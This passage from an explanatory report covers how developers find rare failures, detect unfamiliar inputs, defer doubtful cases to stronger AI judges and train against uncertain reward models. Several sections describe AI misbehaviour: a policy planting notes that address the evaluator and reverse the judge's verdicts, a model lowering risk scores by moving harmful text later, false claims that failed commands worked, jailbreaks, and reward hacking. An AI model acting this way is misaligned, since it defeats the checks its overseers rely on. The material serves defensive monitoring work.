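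Such a trial is expensive because it needs so many labels. Comparing five rules, with five runs each and 4,000 labels per run, would take 100,000 labels, or 200 days of the medicines developer's budget. Researchers could instead eliminate the weaker rules in a simulator and then test only epistemic selection and the best alternative with people, which would take 80 days.

If epistemic selection performed best, and its advantage grew as the uncertainty estimates tracked error more closely, the gain could be attributed to those estimates. If choosing dissimilar responses worked just as well, the developer could get the same saving without an ensemble.

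## Finding the rare inputs that matter

Random sampling was hard to beat on ordinary preference data partly because almost any label provides some information. It is a much weaker baseline when a developer is looking for a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers, because nearly every random label only confirms that an ordinary answer is acceptable.

### How many checks a rare failure takes

If a share *p* of answers fail, then *n* random checks find at least one failure with probability

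1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The chance of finding at least one failure in *n* random checks reaches 95% when *n* is about 3/*p*, where *p* is the failure rate. For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the pharmacists would need about 30,000 checks, or 60 days at 500 a day. In that time the medicines model, which gives 100,000 answers a day, would give about 600 bad answers. A selection rule that made failures ten times as common among the chosen answers would cut the work to about 3,000 checks, or six days.

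Training a judge to recognize the failure takes more than one example. Collecting 50 examples would take an average of 500,000 checks of random answers, compared with 50,000 checks of selected answers. Overall accuracy would not reveal that a judge misses the failure, because a judge that approved every answer would be right 99.99% of the time.

Selected checks that find no failures are harder to interpret than random ones. If a developer checks 30,000 random answers and finds no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, whatever form the failures take. Finding none in 3,000 selected answers supports the same conclusion only if the selection rule makes that kind of failure ten times as common among the selected answers, and nobody can measure this for a kind of failure they haven't seen.

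### Examples that reveal the intended task

Some rare inputs matter because they show which of two rules the developer wants a model to follow. Answer B was one of these inputs, because the leaflet rule and the doctor rule gave different results for it.

In *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) tested whether selecting by least confidence finds such examples. In one of their datasets, the model had to tell landbirds from waterbirds in photographs. The background, land or water, matched the bird in 95% of the training images but only half of the test images, so a model could do well in training by recognizing the background.

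Least confidence chose the mismatched photographs far more often than chance would. Random sampling needed five times as many labels to reach the same accuracy, and with equal numbers of labels, least confidence was 11 percentage points more accurate. Most of this gain came from birds on the wrong background, where accuracy rose by 25 points. The advantage grew as the researchers made mismatched photographs rarer. The reduction in labels was smaller on the other datasets, where random sampling needed 1.8 times as many labels for wildlife photographs from new camera locations and 1.3 times as many for product reviews by new reviewers.

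Least confidence measures only total uncertainty. That was probably enough here because a photograph of a duck has a clear right answer, so most of the model's uncertainty came from what it had not yet learned. Tamkin and colleagues warn that the method needs labels with little noise.

Least confidence sampling also needs a suitable pretrained model. Without pretraining, it gave no benefit or did harm. Even with pretraining, it did no better than random sampling on tissue slides and satellite images, which look very different from the photographs used for pretraining. A judge with little knowledge of pharmacology may likewise fail to pick out the answers that would settle a pharmacological question.

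### Searching for one case in thousands

Mismatched birds made up 1 image in 20, which is common compared with many harmful outputs. In *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks*, Mussmann, Jia and Liang (2020) studied a much rarer case, pairs of questions on Quora that ask the same thing in different words. About 1 in 300,000 possible pairs in their training pool was a duplicate. They simulated labeling using existing annotations and gave each selection rule 232,100 labels.

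| Rule | Duplicates found | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 1 | 2.8% |
| Most similar pairs, chosen once | 16,422 | 25.1% |
| Most uncertain pairs, updated each round | 87,594 | 32.5% |
| Likeliest duplicates, updated each round | 103,181 | 32.4% |

Average precision measures how well the trained model ranks true duplicates above other pairs. Selecting by uncertainty was much better than random sampling, but choosing the likeliest duplicates worked just as well. The two rules are similar when duplicates are this rare. The model gives almost every pair a probability near zero, so a pair with a probability near 0.5 is already among the likeliest duplicates in the pool. On a second task, matching questions to sentences that answer them, uncertainty had a clearer advantage, with an average precision of 20.1% against 15.1%.

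Finding duplicates was not enough by itself. A model trained on every known duplicate and on non-duplicates that the dataset's creators had picked by simple rules reached only 15.4%. The labels chosen round by round included more informative near misses, which a detector needs to avoid false alarms.

OpenAI used a mixture of rules to build its moderation classifier, which flags content such as threats and encouragement of self-harm. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe the system in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. In a sample of user prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats. The team scored a large random sample of production traffic with the latest classifier, then chose texts for labeling in three ways at once:

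1. at random, so that part of the data still reflected ordinary traffic;
2. from texts that scored above a threshold for some category, since these were likely violations;
3. from texts whose score was closest to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.

To test the mixture, Markov and colleagues started a classifier on 6,000 public examples. In each of three rounds, they added about 2,000 labeled texts chosen from 500,000 production texts. Samples chosen by the mixture contained 10 to 22 times as many violations as random samples, depending on the category. Hateful threats made up 0.67% of the mixture's samples, compared with 0.03% of random samples. In a batch of 2,000, that is about 13 texts rather than fewer than one. The resulting classifiers were also more accurate in every category than those trained on random samples.

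The researchers tested all three rules together, so the comparison does not show how much the uncertainty rule contributed. Choosing high-scoring texts could account for much of the increase. The team had GPT-3 write additional examples for categories that were still too rare after several rounds.

Selecting texts with scores near 0.5 can also work poorly when one class is rare. Zhang and Nowak (2024) explain in *SIEVE* that these texts often belong mostly to the common class. If the classifier were perfectly calibrated, half the texts with a score of 0.5 would be violations, but a classifier trained on few or rebalanced examples may be far from calibrated. Suppose the medicines judge gives some answers a score of 0.5 and others 0.9, and only 5% of the first group are bad, compared with half of the second. The pharmacists would then learn more from answers near 0.9.

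Zhang and Nowak estimate the score that best separates the two classes and label texts close to it. They used this method to train small models to imitate GPT-4o's decisions about which web texts to keep. They report that it needed less than a fifth as many GPT-4o labels as random sampling. A developer can make a similar correction by taking a random sample and checking what share of the texts at each score are bad.

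### Google's advertising study

In August 2025, Google reported training detectors for unsafe advertisements with a few hundred expert labels instead of about 100,000 labels from crowdworkers. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, explain the selection method with the example of clickbait, which makes up less than 1% of ads in production traffic:

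1. A language model reads a description of clickbait and labels a large collection of ads as clickbait or benign.
2. An algorithm groups each of the two sets into clusters of similar ads and looks for places where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one.
3. Within each overlap, it finds pairs of ads that are very similar but have opposite labels. If there are too many pairs for the experts to review, it favors those that cover more of the collection.
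4. Experts label the chosen ads. A random part of their labels goes into training and the rest into testing.
5. The newly trained model labels the ads again, and the process repeats until its agreement with the experts matches their agreement with one another or stops improving.

Two similar ads with opposite labels show where the model's decision changes, so one of the labels may well be wrong. The requirement to cover different overlaps keeps the experts from reviewing many copies of the same borderline case.

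The study tested two versions of Gemini Nano, with 1.8 and 3.25 billion parameters, on a simpler and a harder task. Training used roughly 250 to 450 expert-labeled ads. The table shows agreement beyond chance, measured by Cohen's kappa.

| | Simpler task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8B model, crowd labels | .24 | .13 |
| 1.8B model, selected expert labels | .25 | .13 |
| 3.25B model, crowd labels | .36 | .23 |
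| 3.25B model, selected expert labels | .56 | .38 |
| Crowdworkers and experts | .59 | .41 |
| Experts and one another | .81 | .78 |

The larger model agreed with the experts much more after training on the selected ads. The smaller model's agreement barely changed, but it needed far fewer labels to reach the same level. These experiments cut the number of labels roughly 200-fold to 400-fold. The 10,000 in the title refers to larger production models, for which Krause and Chang give no detailed results.

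We cannot credit the gain to selection alone, because the two training sets also differed in who labeled them and in their share of violations. As the table shows, the crowdworkers often disagreed with the experts whose judgments the model was supposed to reproduce. Krause and Chang say that expert labels reliably beat crowd labels only when the expert labels' kappa is above about .8. About 40% of the ads in the selected sets were violations, compared with about 5% of the crowd-labeled ads.

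The test set may have favored the selected data too. The same procedure had chosen its ads, so it resembled the expert-labeled training data more than it resembled ordinary traffic. The study could have separated these effects by having experts label a few hundred random ads and testing all the models on another random sample.

Selection helped find violations. The expert-labeled training sets contained at least 100 of them, and finding that many by random sampling would have taken more than 10,000 expert reviews if violations were as rare as clickbait.

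The method needed only one model's labels and a measure of similarity between ads, with no estimate of epistemic uncertainty. An earlier Google system, described in *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra and colleagues, 2024), also used no such estimate. It reduced 400 million image ads to fewer than 400,000 for review by a language model. The system searched for images similar to known violations and for accounts with a history of violations, then removed duplicates and sampled for variety. Similarity search is a strong and simple place to start for a developer who already has examples of a failure.

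### Failures the model is confident about

Similarity search is much less useful for finding failures unlike any known one. Google's later method has a related weakness. If the first model confidently labels every ad of some harmful type as benign, there will be no nearby pairs with opposite labels, so no expert will see those ads. Uncertainty-based selection also misses confident errors.

The way developers collect their first examples makes this more likely. Random sampling finds too few rare cases, so developers often search for keywords. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Silcock and Löwe, 2026) gives the example of searching for news about contraception with the phrase "birth control", which mostly returns articles about Catholic views. Similarly, a medicines developer who searched for "overdose" might train a judge that recognizes dangerous doses but misses dangerous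 drug interactions.

Silcock and Löwe tested whether active learning corrects such gaps. In one task, the target class was hate speech against religious groups, which made up 1.34% of the training comments. The classifier started with 50 hateful comments, all aimed at Muslims, and 50 comments from outside the target class. Each rule then chose 1,000 more comments to label. A second task used news articles, with sports stories missing from the initial examples of the target class. The table shows the average share of target texts that the final classifiers found over 25 runs.

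| Rule | Omitted news topic | Omitted religions | Hate speech against Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 56% | 17% | 49% |
| Least confidence | 90% | 2% | 10% |
| Information gain, with dropout | 87% | 9% | 23% |
| Core-set selection | 90% | 16% | 30% |
| Discriminative selection | 91% | 55% | 53% |

On news, every selection rule found most of the stories on the omitted topic, sports, probably because they are easy to recognize once a few have labels. On hate speech, both uncertainty rules did worse than random sampling. Information gain is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, but versions of a classifier made by dropout can easily all fail on the same kinds of input.

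Discriminative selection trains a second classifier to tell labeled texts from unlabeled ones, then chooses the texts that look least like anything labeled so far. It does not use the first classifier's confidence. It selected 101 hateful comments, 94 of which targeted the omitted religions. Least confidence selected 69 hateful comments, about 27 of which targeted those religions.

Silcock and Löwe attribute the poor results of uncertainty sampling to confident errors on the omitted groups. This can only be part of the explanation, because least confidence also found just 5% of hate speech when the initial examples covered all the religions. Random sampling's figures are higher partly because its classifiers flagged more comments. Core-set selection also picks texts unlike the labeled ones, yet it did no better than random sampling, and the reason is unclear from the experiment. Even the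 best classifiers were wrong about more than four-fifths of the comments they flagged. The result is still a clear reason not to use every label on uncertain cases when the target is rare and hard to recognize.

The medicines developer could follow OpenAI's example and split each day's 500 checks among random, suspicious and borderline answers, then add a share for answers unlike any the pharmacists have labeled. The random share is small, but it is the only one whose chance of finding a failure does not depend on the judge or on a measure of similarity.

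None of these rules can find a type of input that is absent from the pool. If no user has yet asked about a new drug, the pool contains no answers about it to select, however well the judge estimates its uncertainty. The developer would have to generate such questions or wait for users to ask them.

### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

A developer can still estimate how serious the unseen failures might be by examining the near misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) does this by measuring each input's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response shows a particular bad behavior. A question that produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts will almost certainly pass a single check, but its elicitation probability shows that it is riskier than one that does so once in a billion.

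The method converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), and takes the ten highest scores in the test set. For each, it estimates S(ψ), the share of inputs that score higher, and fits a straight line:

log S(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

Extending the line to S = 1/*n* gives a forecast of the highest score among *n* inputs. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample, gives reasons to expect a line like this under fairly general conditions.

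Suppose the developer measures the probability of a dangerous dose on 1,000 questions, and the fitted line passes through one in a million for the riskiest 1% of questions and one in 10,000 for the riskiest 0.1%.

| Share of questions at least this risky | Chance of a dangerous dose | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
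| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |

Between the first two rows, the exponent of the probability shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4. A straight line means it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold step, to about −2.7 and then −1.8. The riskiest question in a typical day's 100,000 would therefore have about a 1.7% chance of producing a dangerous dose, although none of the 1,000 test questions had a chance close to that.

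Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about dangerous substances. When they used a sample of 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their sample sizes, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts depend heavily on which inputs happen to have the ten highest scores. Jones and colleagues also assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the test set.

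Such small probabilities are hard to measure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. The model complied with 1.6% of them when only its most predictable answer was counted, but with 74% at least once when each request was tried 10,000 times. To reduce the number of attempts, they sampled from a modified model that produced harmful outputs more often, then weighted each output by its probability under the original model relative to the modified one. This gave similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

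Angell and colleagues also used the estimates to forecast the worst risk on unseen requests. The forecasts were accurate, but the researchers had randomly split rewordings of the same requests between the test set and the simulated deployment, so the unseen requests were similar to those in the test set.

Forecasts can fail badly when deployment contains a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes a prompt type that occurs once in 100 million prompts. A test set of a million prompts would probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion would contain about 100. If the model's scores on common prompts carry little information about its behavior on the rare ones, no method of extrapolating from those scores can correct the forecast. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the method of Jones and colleagues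 underestimated the highest chance of a response beginning with an offensive word for all eleven models they tested.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model so that its highest scores follow a line. On the toxic prompts, a small amount of this training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2. The training requires scores on large training sets, so it mainly suits developers who need many forecasts from small samples. A model might also learn to lower its risk scores without becoming safer, for example by putting the harmful part later in its response, so they recommend checking the model with measurements that training did not use.

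## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and passing them to a better judge

A forecast and a judge's calibration based on last month's test set hold only while this month's inputs resemble that set. The medicines developer therefore has to notice when inputs change, and needs a more reliable judge for cases the cheap one can no longer handle.

### What can change

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) classifies shifts by which part of the data changes. In covariate shift, the inputs *x* change but the rule linking each input to its correct label, P(*y* | *x*), stays the same. In concept shift, that rule changes. During training, the developer also has to deal with policy drift, in which each update changes the answers the judge has to score.

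| Change | Example | Can the judge's uncertainty reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of input | Users start asking about a newly approved drug | Often, if the judge represents the new questions differently from old ones |
| Same inputs, new correct answer | A regulator lowers the maximum dose of an old drug | No |
| Policy drift | The policy's answers get longer and more assertive | Only in part |

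A judge's uncertainty depends on the input and the judge's parameters. When a regulator lowers a maximum dose, neither changes, so the judge approves the old dose as confidently as before. Detectors that examine only the inputs also miss the change. The developer can learn of it only from fresh verdicts or the regulator's announcement.

Policy drift can raise the judge's uncertainty by changing the responses it scores. But training also steers the policy toward answers that the judge scores too highly with low uncertainty. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) measures drift without using uncertainty, by computing how far a trained policy's responses are from its starting version's responses in the reward model's internal representations.

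LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, cite a 2019 finding by Ovadia and colleagues that classifiers become less accurate and less calibrated under distribution shift. They then tested a reward model on English summaries and on translations into French, Spanish and German. When only the summaries were translated, accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.7% and calibration error rose from 0.145 to 0.200. Translating only the source texts reduced accuracy much less and slightly improved calibration.

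LeVine and colleagues also replaced, added and deleted random words. Calibration was worst after moderate changes, because accuracy fell sooner than confidence. When most of the text was nonsense, confidence fell as well and calibration recovered. A developer should therefore worry most about inputs that are only slightly unfamiliar.

### Detection from the model's uncertainty

The simplest detector of this kind uses an ensemble of reward models. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) measures how unfamiliar a response is by the spread of the scores that *K* reward models give it:

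U(x) = standard deviation of r₁(x), …, r_K(x)

This measure has a flaw when the reward models learn from preference comparisons, because such training determines only the difference between two responses' scores, as Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. One reward model might give a pair of answers 1 and 3, while another gives them 11 and 13. Both models put the second answer 2 points ahead, but their scores for each answer differ by 10 points.

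Xu and colleagues therefore estimate uncertainty for pairs of responses. Their network passes the last layer's activations through a fixed set of random cosine functions to get a list of numbers φ, and then computes

u = √(1 + λ φᵀ Σ φ)

where Σ is a covariance matrix computed from the training pairs and λ sets the scale. As with the last-layer Laplace approximation, *u* is high when φ points in a direction that was rare in training. It needs only one model and one pass per pair. On average, *u* was higher on two benchmarks of unfamiliar comparisons than on data like the training set, and the reward model was less accurate on the pairs with high *u*.

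### Detection from the inputs

Other detectors measure how unusual an input is and ignore how uncertain the judge is about it. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance. The developer records the activations *h* for many familiar inputs, computes their mean μ and covariance Σ, and scores a new input by

distance = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

The covariance makes the distance sensitive to unusual combinations of features. Suppose one feature measures an answer's length, another measures how many drugs it mentions, and their correlation is 0.9. An answer one standard deviation above average on both has a distance of about 1.0. An answer one standard deviation above average on length but one below on drugs has a distance of about 4.5.

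Density scores use a model that predicts text. The developer fine-tunes it on familiar conversations and flags those to which it gives low probability, usually measured by perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token)

Rare words raise perplexity even in a familiar kind of conversation. Yang and colleagues describe a remedy that compares the text's probability under the fine-tuned model with its probability under the original pretrained model. Rare words lower both probabilities, so their effect largely cancels out.

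The energy score uses the size of a classifier's raw outputs, before the step that turns them into probabilities. LeVine and colleagues adapted it to the two scores that a reward model gives a pair of responses:

energy = −log(e^r₁ + e^r₂)

Higher energy is meant to indicate a less familiar pair. The AUROC for telling translated summaries from English ones was 0.73, and only 0.63 when the source texts were in another language instead. The results may be weak partly because energy depends on the absolute level of *r*₁ and *r*₂, which preference training does not determine. Two familiar but bad answers would also have high energy because both score low.

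A developer with a batch of recent inputs can train a classifier to tell them from older ones. If the training data contain equal numbers of each, and the classifier gives an input probability *c* of being recent, then

P_new(x) / P_old(x) ≈ c / (1 − c)

An input with *c* = 0.9 belongs to a kind that is about nine times as common as it was before. Discriminative selection, one of the rules Silcock and Löwe tested, uses the same kind of classifier. If the classifier does no better than chance on held-out inputs, the developer has found no sign of a shift, although a weak classifier can miss one.

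A developer can use a two-sample test to check whether two batches of inputs differ by more than chance would explain. The developer might compute the distance between the batches' average activations, then shuffle the inputs between the batches 1,000 times and recompute the distance each time. If only two shuffles produce a distance as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. The test can detect a gradual change in which no single input looks strange, but it doesn't identify which answers the developer should review.

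On large batches, the test will also detect changes that hardly matter. If the share of questions about children rose from 5.0% to 5.3% between two days with 100,000 questions each, the difference would be about three standard errors. The developer would still have to check whether the judge makes more mistakes on those questions.

### Finding failures absent from the training data

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is useful only if it helps find the failures among them. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, trained their own safety classifiers on a deliberately narrow dataset, then tested them on seven kinds of failure that the dataset left out, including jailbreaks, extreme flattery and false claims that a failed software command had worked. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of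 familiar, harmless conversations.

The table shows results for classifiers built on Gemma 2 9B. The last column gives the share of harmless conversations flagged after translation into Swahili, which was also absent from the training data.

| Detector | Unfamiliar failures caught | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Safety classifier | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| Highest score among five classifiers | 37.1% | 0.0% |
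| Classifier plus a prompted model's stated uncertainty | 41.2% | 1.1% |
| Classifier plus perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| Classifier plus Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| The same, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

The single classifier caught 90.8% of failures of the kinds it had trained on, so most of its accuracy did not carry over to other kinds. The ensemble was no better because its members gave highly correlated scores. The ensemble also used the highest of its five scores rather than their spread, so this result does not fully test whether disagreement between members works as a detector.

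Adding the Mahalanobis distance helped most with jailbreaks, raising the share caught from 46.3% to 64.7%. It hardly helped with insecure code, where the share rose from zero to 1.8%. Perplexity missed false claims about software commands, probably because a few odd tokens barely change the average over a long conversation. In a second family of models, a classifier with 1.5 billion parameters combined with the best detector worked at least as well as a classifier about 20 times larger on its own.

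On this evidence, measures of unfamiliarity find more new failures than measures of uncertainty do, but they produce far more false alarms. If Swahili grew to 2% of a service's million daily outputs, the classifier with Mahalanobis distance would flag about 19,700 harmless conversations a day, or about 1,500 after the developer added the 20 examples. The false alarms are therefore manageable once someone has checked a few and confirmed that they are harmless.

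### Passing doubtful cases to a better judge

Blocking every flagged answer would frustrate users, so the developer can pass them to a more reliable judge, such as a large reasoning model or a pharmacist. A review is worth its cost when

(cheap judge's error rate − expensive judge's error rate) × cost of an error > cost of a review

If the cheap judge misjudges 10% of a certain kind of answer, the expensive one misjudges 2%, and a wrong verdict costs $50, the developer should pay up to $4 for a review by the expensive judge. When pharmacists are evenly divided on an answer, a review doesn't help, because neither judge can reliably predict the next pharmacist's verdict.

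Xu and colleagues applied this reasoning by passing pairs with high *u* to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. On RM-Bench, which tests whether judges can tell good content from attractive style, their reward model was right 68.0% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 88.1%. Passing on the 44% of pairs with the highest *u* gave an overall accuracy of 81.9%, while passing on the same number of random pairs gave 77.1%. Because the main comparison was with random choice, it does not show that *u* works better than the simple gap between two scores.

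They also trained a policy with each kind of deferral. With roughly 18% of pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1, the policy's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, was 29.8% with uncertainty-based deferral and 28.5% with random deferral. That difference is small enough to be due to chance.

Deferral has worked well with newer judges that output probabilities without writing text. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) used Jev as the cheap judge and GPT-6 as the expensive one. They judged each pair of answers in both orders, accepted Jev's verdict when its confidence was above a threshold, and otherwise deferred to GPT-6. On 1,610 new pairs, this method sent 31% to GPT-6 and was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the price.

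How much a developer saves depends on the task. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) combined cheap judges with Claude Opus 5.5. On a test of instruction following, the combination matched Opus when 17% of the cases were passed to it. On harder questions of correctness, the combination was still two points below Opus when 60% were passed on. Confidence was also better at identifying the errors of the stronger cheap judges than those of a small one with four billion parameters.

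Errors made with high confidence never reach the better judge. Li and colleagues found that, among Jev's verdicts with at least 90% confidence, 7.9% were wrong when the worse answer in a pair was more elaborately written, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was. On general responses without a reference text, Jev's verdicts matched human labels only 53.5% of the time, but its average confidence was 0.91. GPT-5.4 did hardly better, so deferring to a stronger model would not have helped there.

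Text inside an answer can also mislead the judge. Subramanian added a note addressed to the evaluator at the end of wrong answers and measured how often it reversed a correct verdict. The rate ranged from zero to 49% across 14 cheap judges, and was 23% for Jev. A developer should run this test before letting a judge score a policy in training, since the policy could learn to write such notes.

### Setting the threshold

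The developer can set the confidence threshold by trying several values on a few hundred answers that pharmacists have labeled. Chance makes some thresholds look better than they are, so the lowest one at which the accepted verdicts meet the target error rate may miss that target on new answers.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses an upper confidence limit on the error rate to set the threshold. The method starts from a very strict threshold and lowers it step by step, stopping before the limit exceeds the target. Suppose the target is 5%, and at some threshold the cheap judge is wrong on 10 of the 200 answers it accepts. The observed error rate is 5%, but the 90% upper limit is about 7.6%, so the developer has to keep a stricter threshold.

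In a test on pairs of summaries, the target was 90% agreement with people. Choosing GPT-4's threshold by the observed agreement rate met that target in only 47.5% of 1,000 random splits of the data. The stricter rule, applied to a chain of three judges, met it in 90.8% of splits, and the judges still gave verdicts on 55.7% of the pairs. Li and colleagues found a similar benefit with about 100 labels, where using a confidence limit cut the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%.

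### A shift that leaves the review budget unchanged

Suppose the medicines service has grown to a million outputs a day, 1,000 of which are bad, and the developer can afford to review 10,000 a day. The cheap judge passes the 10,000 outputs it is least confident about to the expensive judge, which correctly flags every bad output it receives. At first, the cheap judge passes on 60% of the bad outputs. Then users start asking about unfamiliar drugs, the cheap judge gives wrong verdicts with high confidence on many of the answers, and the share of bad outputs it passes on falls to 10%.

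| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews a day | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Bad outputs reviewed | 600 | 100 |
| Bad outputs that reach users | 400 | 900 |
| Share of reviews that find a bad output | 6% | 1% |

More than twice as many bad outputs reach users, but the developer's spending stays the same. With a fixed confidence threshold instead of a fixed number of reviews, spending would fall slightly, to 9,500 reviews if the same 9,400 harmless outputs stayed below the threshold. Comparing the judge with random selection would not reveal the problem either, because 10,000 random reviews would find only about 10 bad outputs.

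The fall from 6% to 1% is a visible sign of a problem, but it could also happen because the policy improved. If the policy gave only 167 bad outputs a day and the judge still sent up 60% of them, it would also find about 100.

To tell the two cases apart, the developer has to check outputs that the judge did not escalate. About 0.04% of these were bad before the shift and about 0.09% afterward. A random sample of 20,000 should contain about 8 bad outputs at the first rate and 18 at the second. If the developer set aside 1,000 reviews a day, checking the sample would take 20 days.

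A quicker check is to insert 100 outputs already known to be bad and count how many the judge passes to the better judge. The count would fall from about 60 to about 10 only if the inserted outputs resembled the new failures. A developer can write suitable examples straight away if an input detector shows that questions about a new drug have appeared.

Higher spending is a sign of unfamiliar inputs when they make the judge doubtful rather than confidently wrong. For two difficult new sets of questions, Li and colleagues collected 100 new labels per set and chose the thresholds again. Their cascade then passed 74% of pairs to a better judge and matched GPT-6's accuracy.

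### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction turns a judge's probabilities into a set of possible verdicts that contains the right one with a chosen probability. It does not require the judge to be calibrated. The developer takes *n* labeled answers that the judge did not train on, and scores each one by

score = 1 − probability the judge gave to the pharmacist's actual verdict

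For a tolerated error rate α, let *q* be the score at rank (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the lowest. For a new answer, the set contains every verdict whose score would be at most *q*. The guarantee is

P(the set contains the pharmacist's verdict) ≥ 1 − α

With 99 labeled answers and α = 0.1, *q* is the 90th lowest score. If the new answer comes from the same distribution as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

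If *q* is 0.7, the set includes any verdict with a probability of at least 30%. If the judge assigns acceptance a 95% probability, the set contains only "accept". If it assigns acceptance 60%, the set contains both verdicts, and the developer sends the answer for review.

The guarantee is an average over all inputs, so it protects poorly against rare failures. In the example with a million outputs, a judge that always gave the set "accept" would easily meet a 90% guarantee. The developer could compute *q* separately from examples of bad outputs, but would need enough of them.

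The proof assumes that the new answer is *exchangeable* with the labeled ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 scores is equally likely. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. If all the labeled answers concerned adults, and the judge does worse on questions about children, the scores for new answers about children will tend to be among the highest. If 40% of the new scores exceed *q*, the sets will contain the right verdict only 60% of the time, and the developer will see nothing unusual in the sets.

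When only the inputs have changed, the developer can give more weight to labeled answers that resemble the new ones, using the ratio from the classifier that separates old inputs from recent ones. Reweighting cannot help if no labeled answer resembles the new ones or if the correct verdicts have changed.

Jung and colleagues' guarantee needs a similar assumption. They tested the method by setting thresholds on responses from one group of chatbots and applying them to responses from another. It still met its target in more than 90% of trials. Both groups had answered requests from the same public website, so the shift was mild and the result is little evidence of how the method would perform on an unfamiliar subject.

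### Agents on long tasks

An AI agent may take dozens of steps before it finishes a task, and a developer would like to pass a failing attempt to a better judge early. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether uncertainty makes this possible. Five open models researched hard questions on the web and stated their confidence at every step. The researchers also recorded the uncertainty in each step's token probabilities.

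At the end of a task, the agents' stated confidence separated failures from successes with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, none of the signals averaged above 0.60, and 90% of the way through they were all still below 0.70. Combining the signals did not help. At the halfway point, the agents' average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the attempts succeeded.

Li and colleagues attribute this to agents changing direction. On one question set, 87% of attempts contained at least one explicit change of approach, and the average attempt had 8.5. An agent's confidence in a line of search is a poor predictor of success once the agent has abandoned it. The correlation between confidence and success was below 0.15 before the last change and between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it, though some of the rise could be because the later steps are closer to the final answer.

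Coding tasks were an exception. Halfway through a task, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 for the three models tested. Code changes persist, so an early mistake constrains later work. The agents also changed direction less often on coding tasks.

On research tasks, restarting attempts that ended with low confidence gave more correct answers for the same number of steps than asking the agent to reconsider whenever its confidence dropped. But a medicines agent cannot undo an order for a repeat prescription by starting again. The study measured whether an agent would fail at its task, not whether its next action would be harmful. Even if final confidence predicts the outcome well, a developer still needs a judge to check irreversible actions before the agent takes them.

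*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that calibrated confidence in each step is not enough to give calibrated confidence in the whole task. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, each with a 95% chance of being correct, and reports 95% confidence in each. If errors occur independently, all ten steps are correct in about 60% of attempts. If errors always occur together in the same attempts, all ten are correct in 95% of attempts. The confidence in each step is perfectly calibrated in both cases, so the developer can only find out which case applies by recording complete attempts.

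In experiments with four models and attempts of up to 50 steps, Lin and colleagues found that an agent's stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all stages also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in long attempts. Developers who test an agent's calibration should therefore report it separately for early and late steps, and for short and long tasks.

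## Training cautiously against an uncertain reward model

A policy may write millions of answers during training, so the developer can't send every answer with an uncertain reward to a better judge. The developer can lower those rewards instead.

### How training finds the reward model's errors

Suppose a reward model badly overrates one answer in 1,000. This hardly affects its accuracy on random answers. But training makes high-scoring answers more likely, and the overrated ones score among the highest. The measured reward therefore keeps rising, while the pharmacists' opinion of the answers improves at first and then gets worse. This is *reward overoptimization*, a form of reward hacking.

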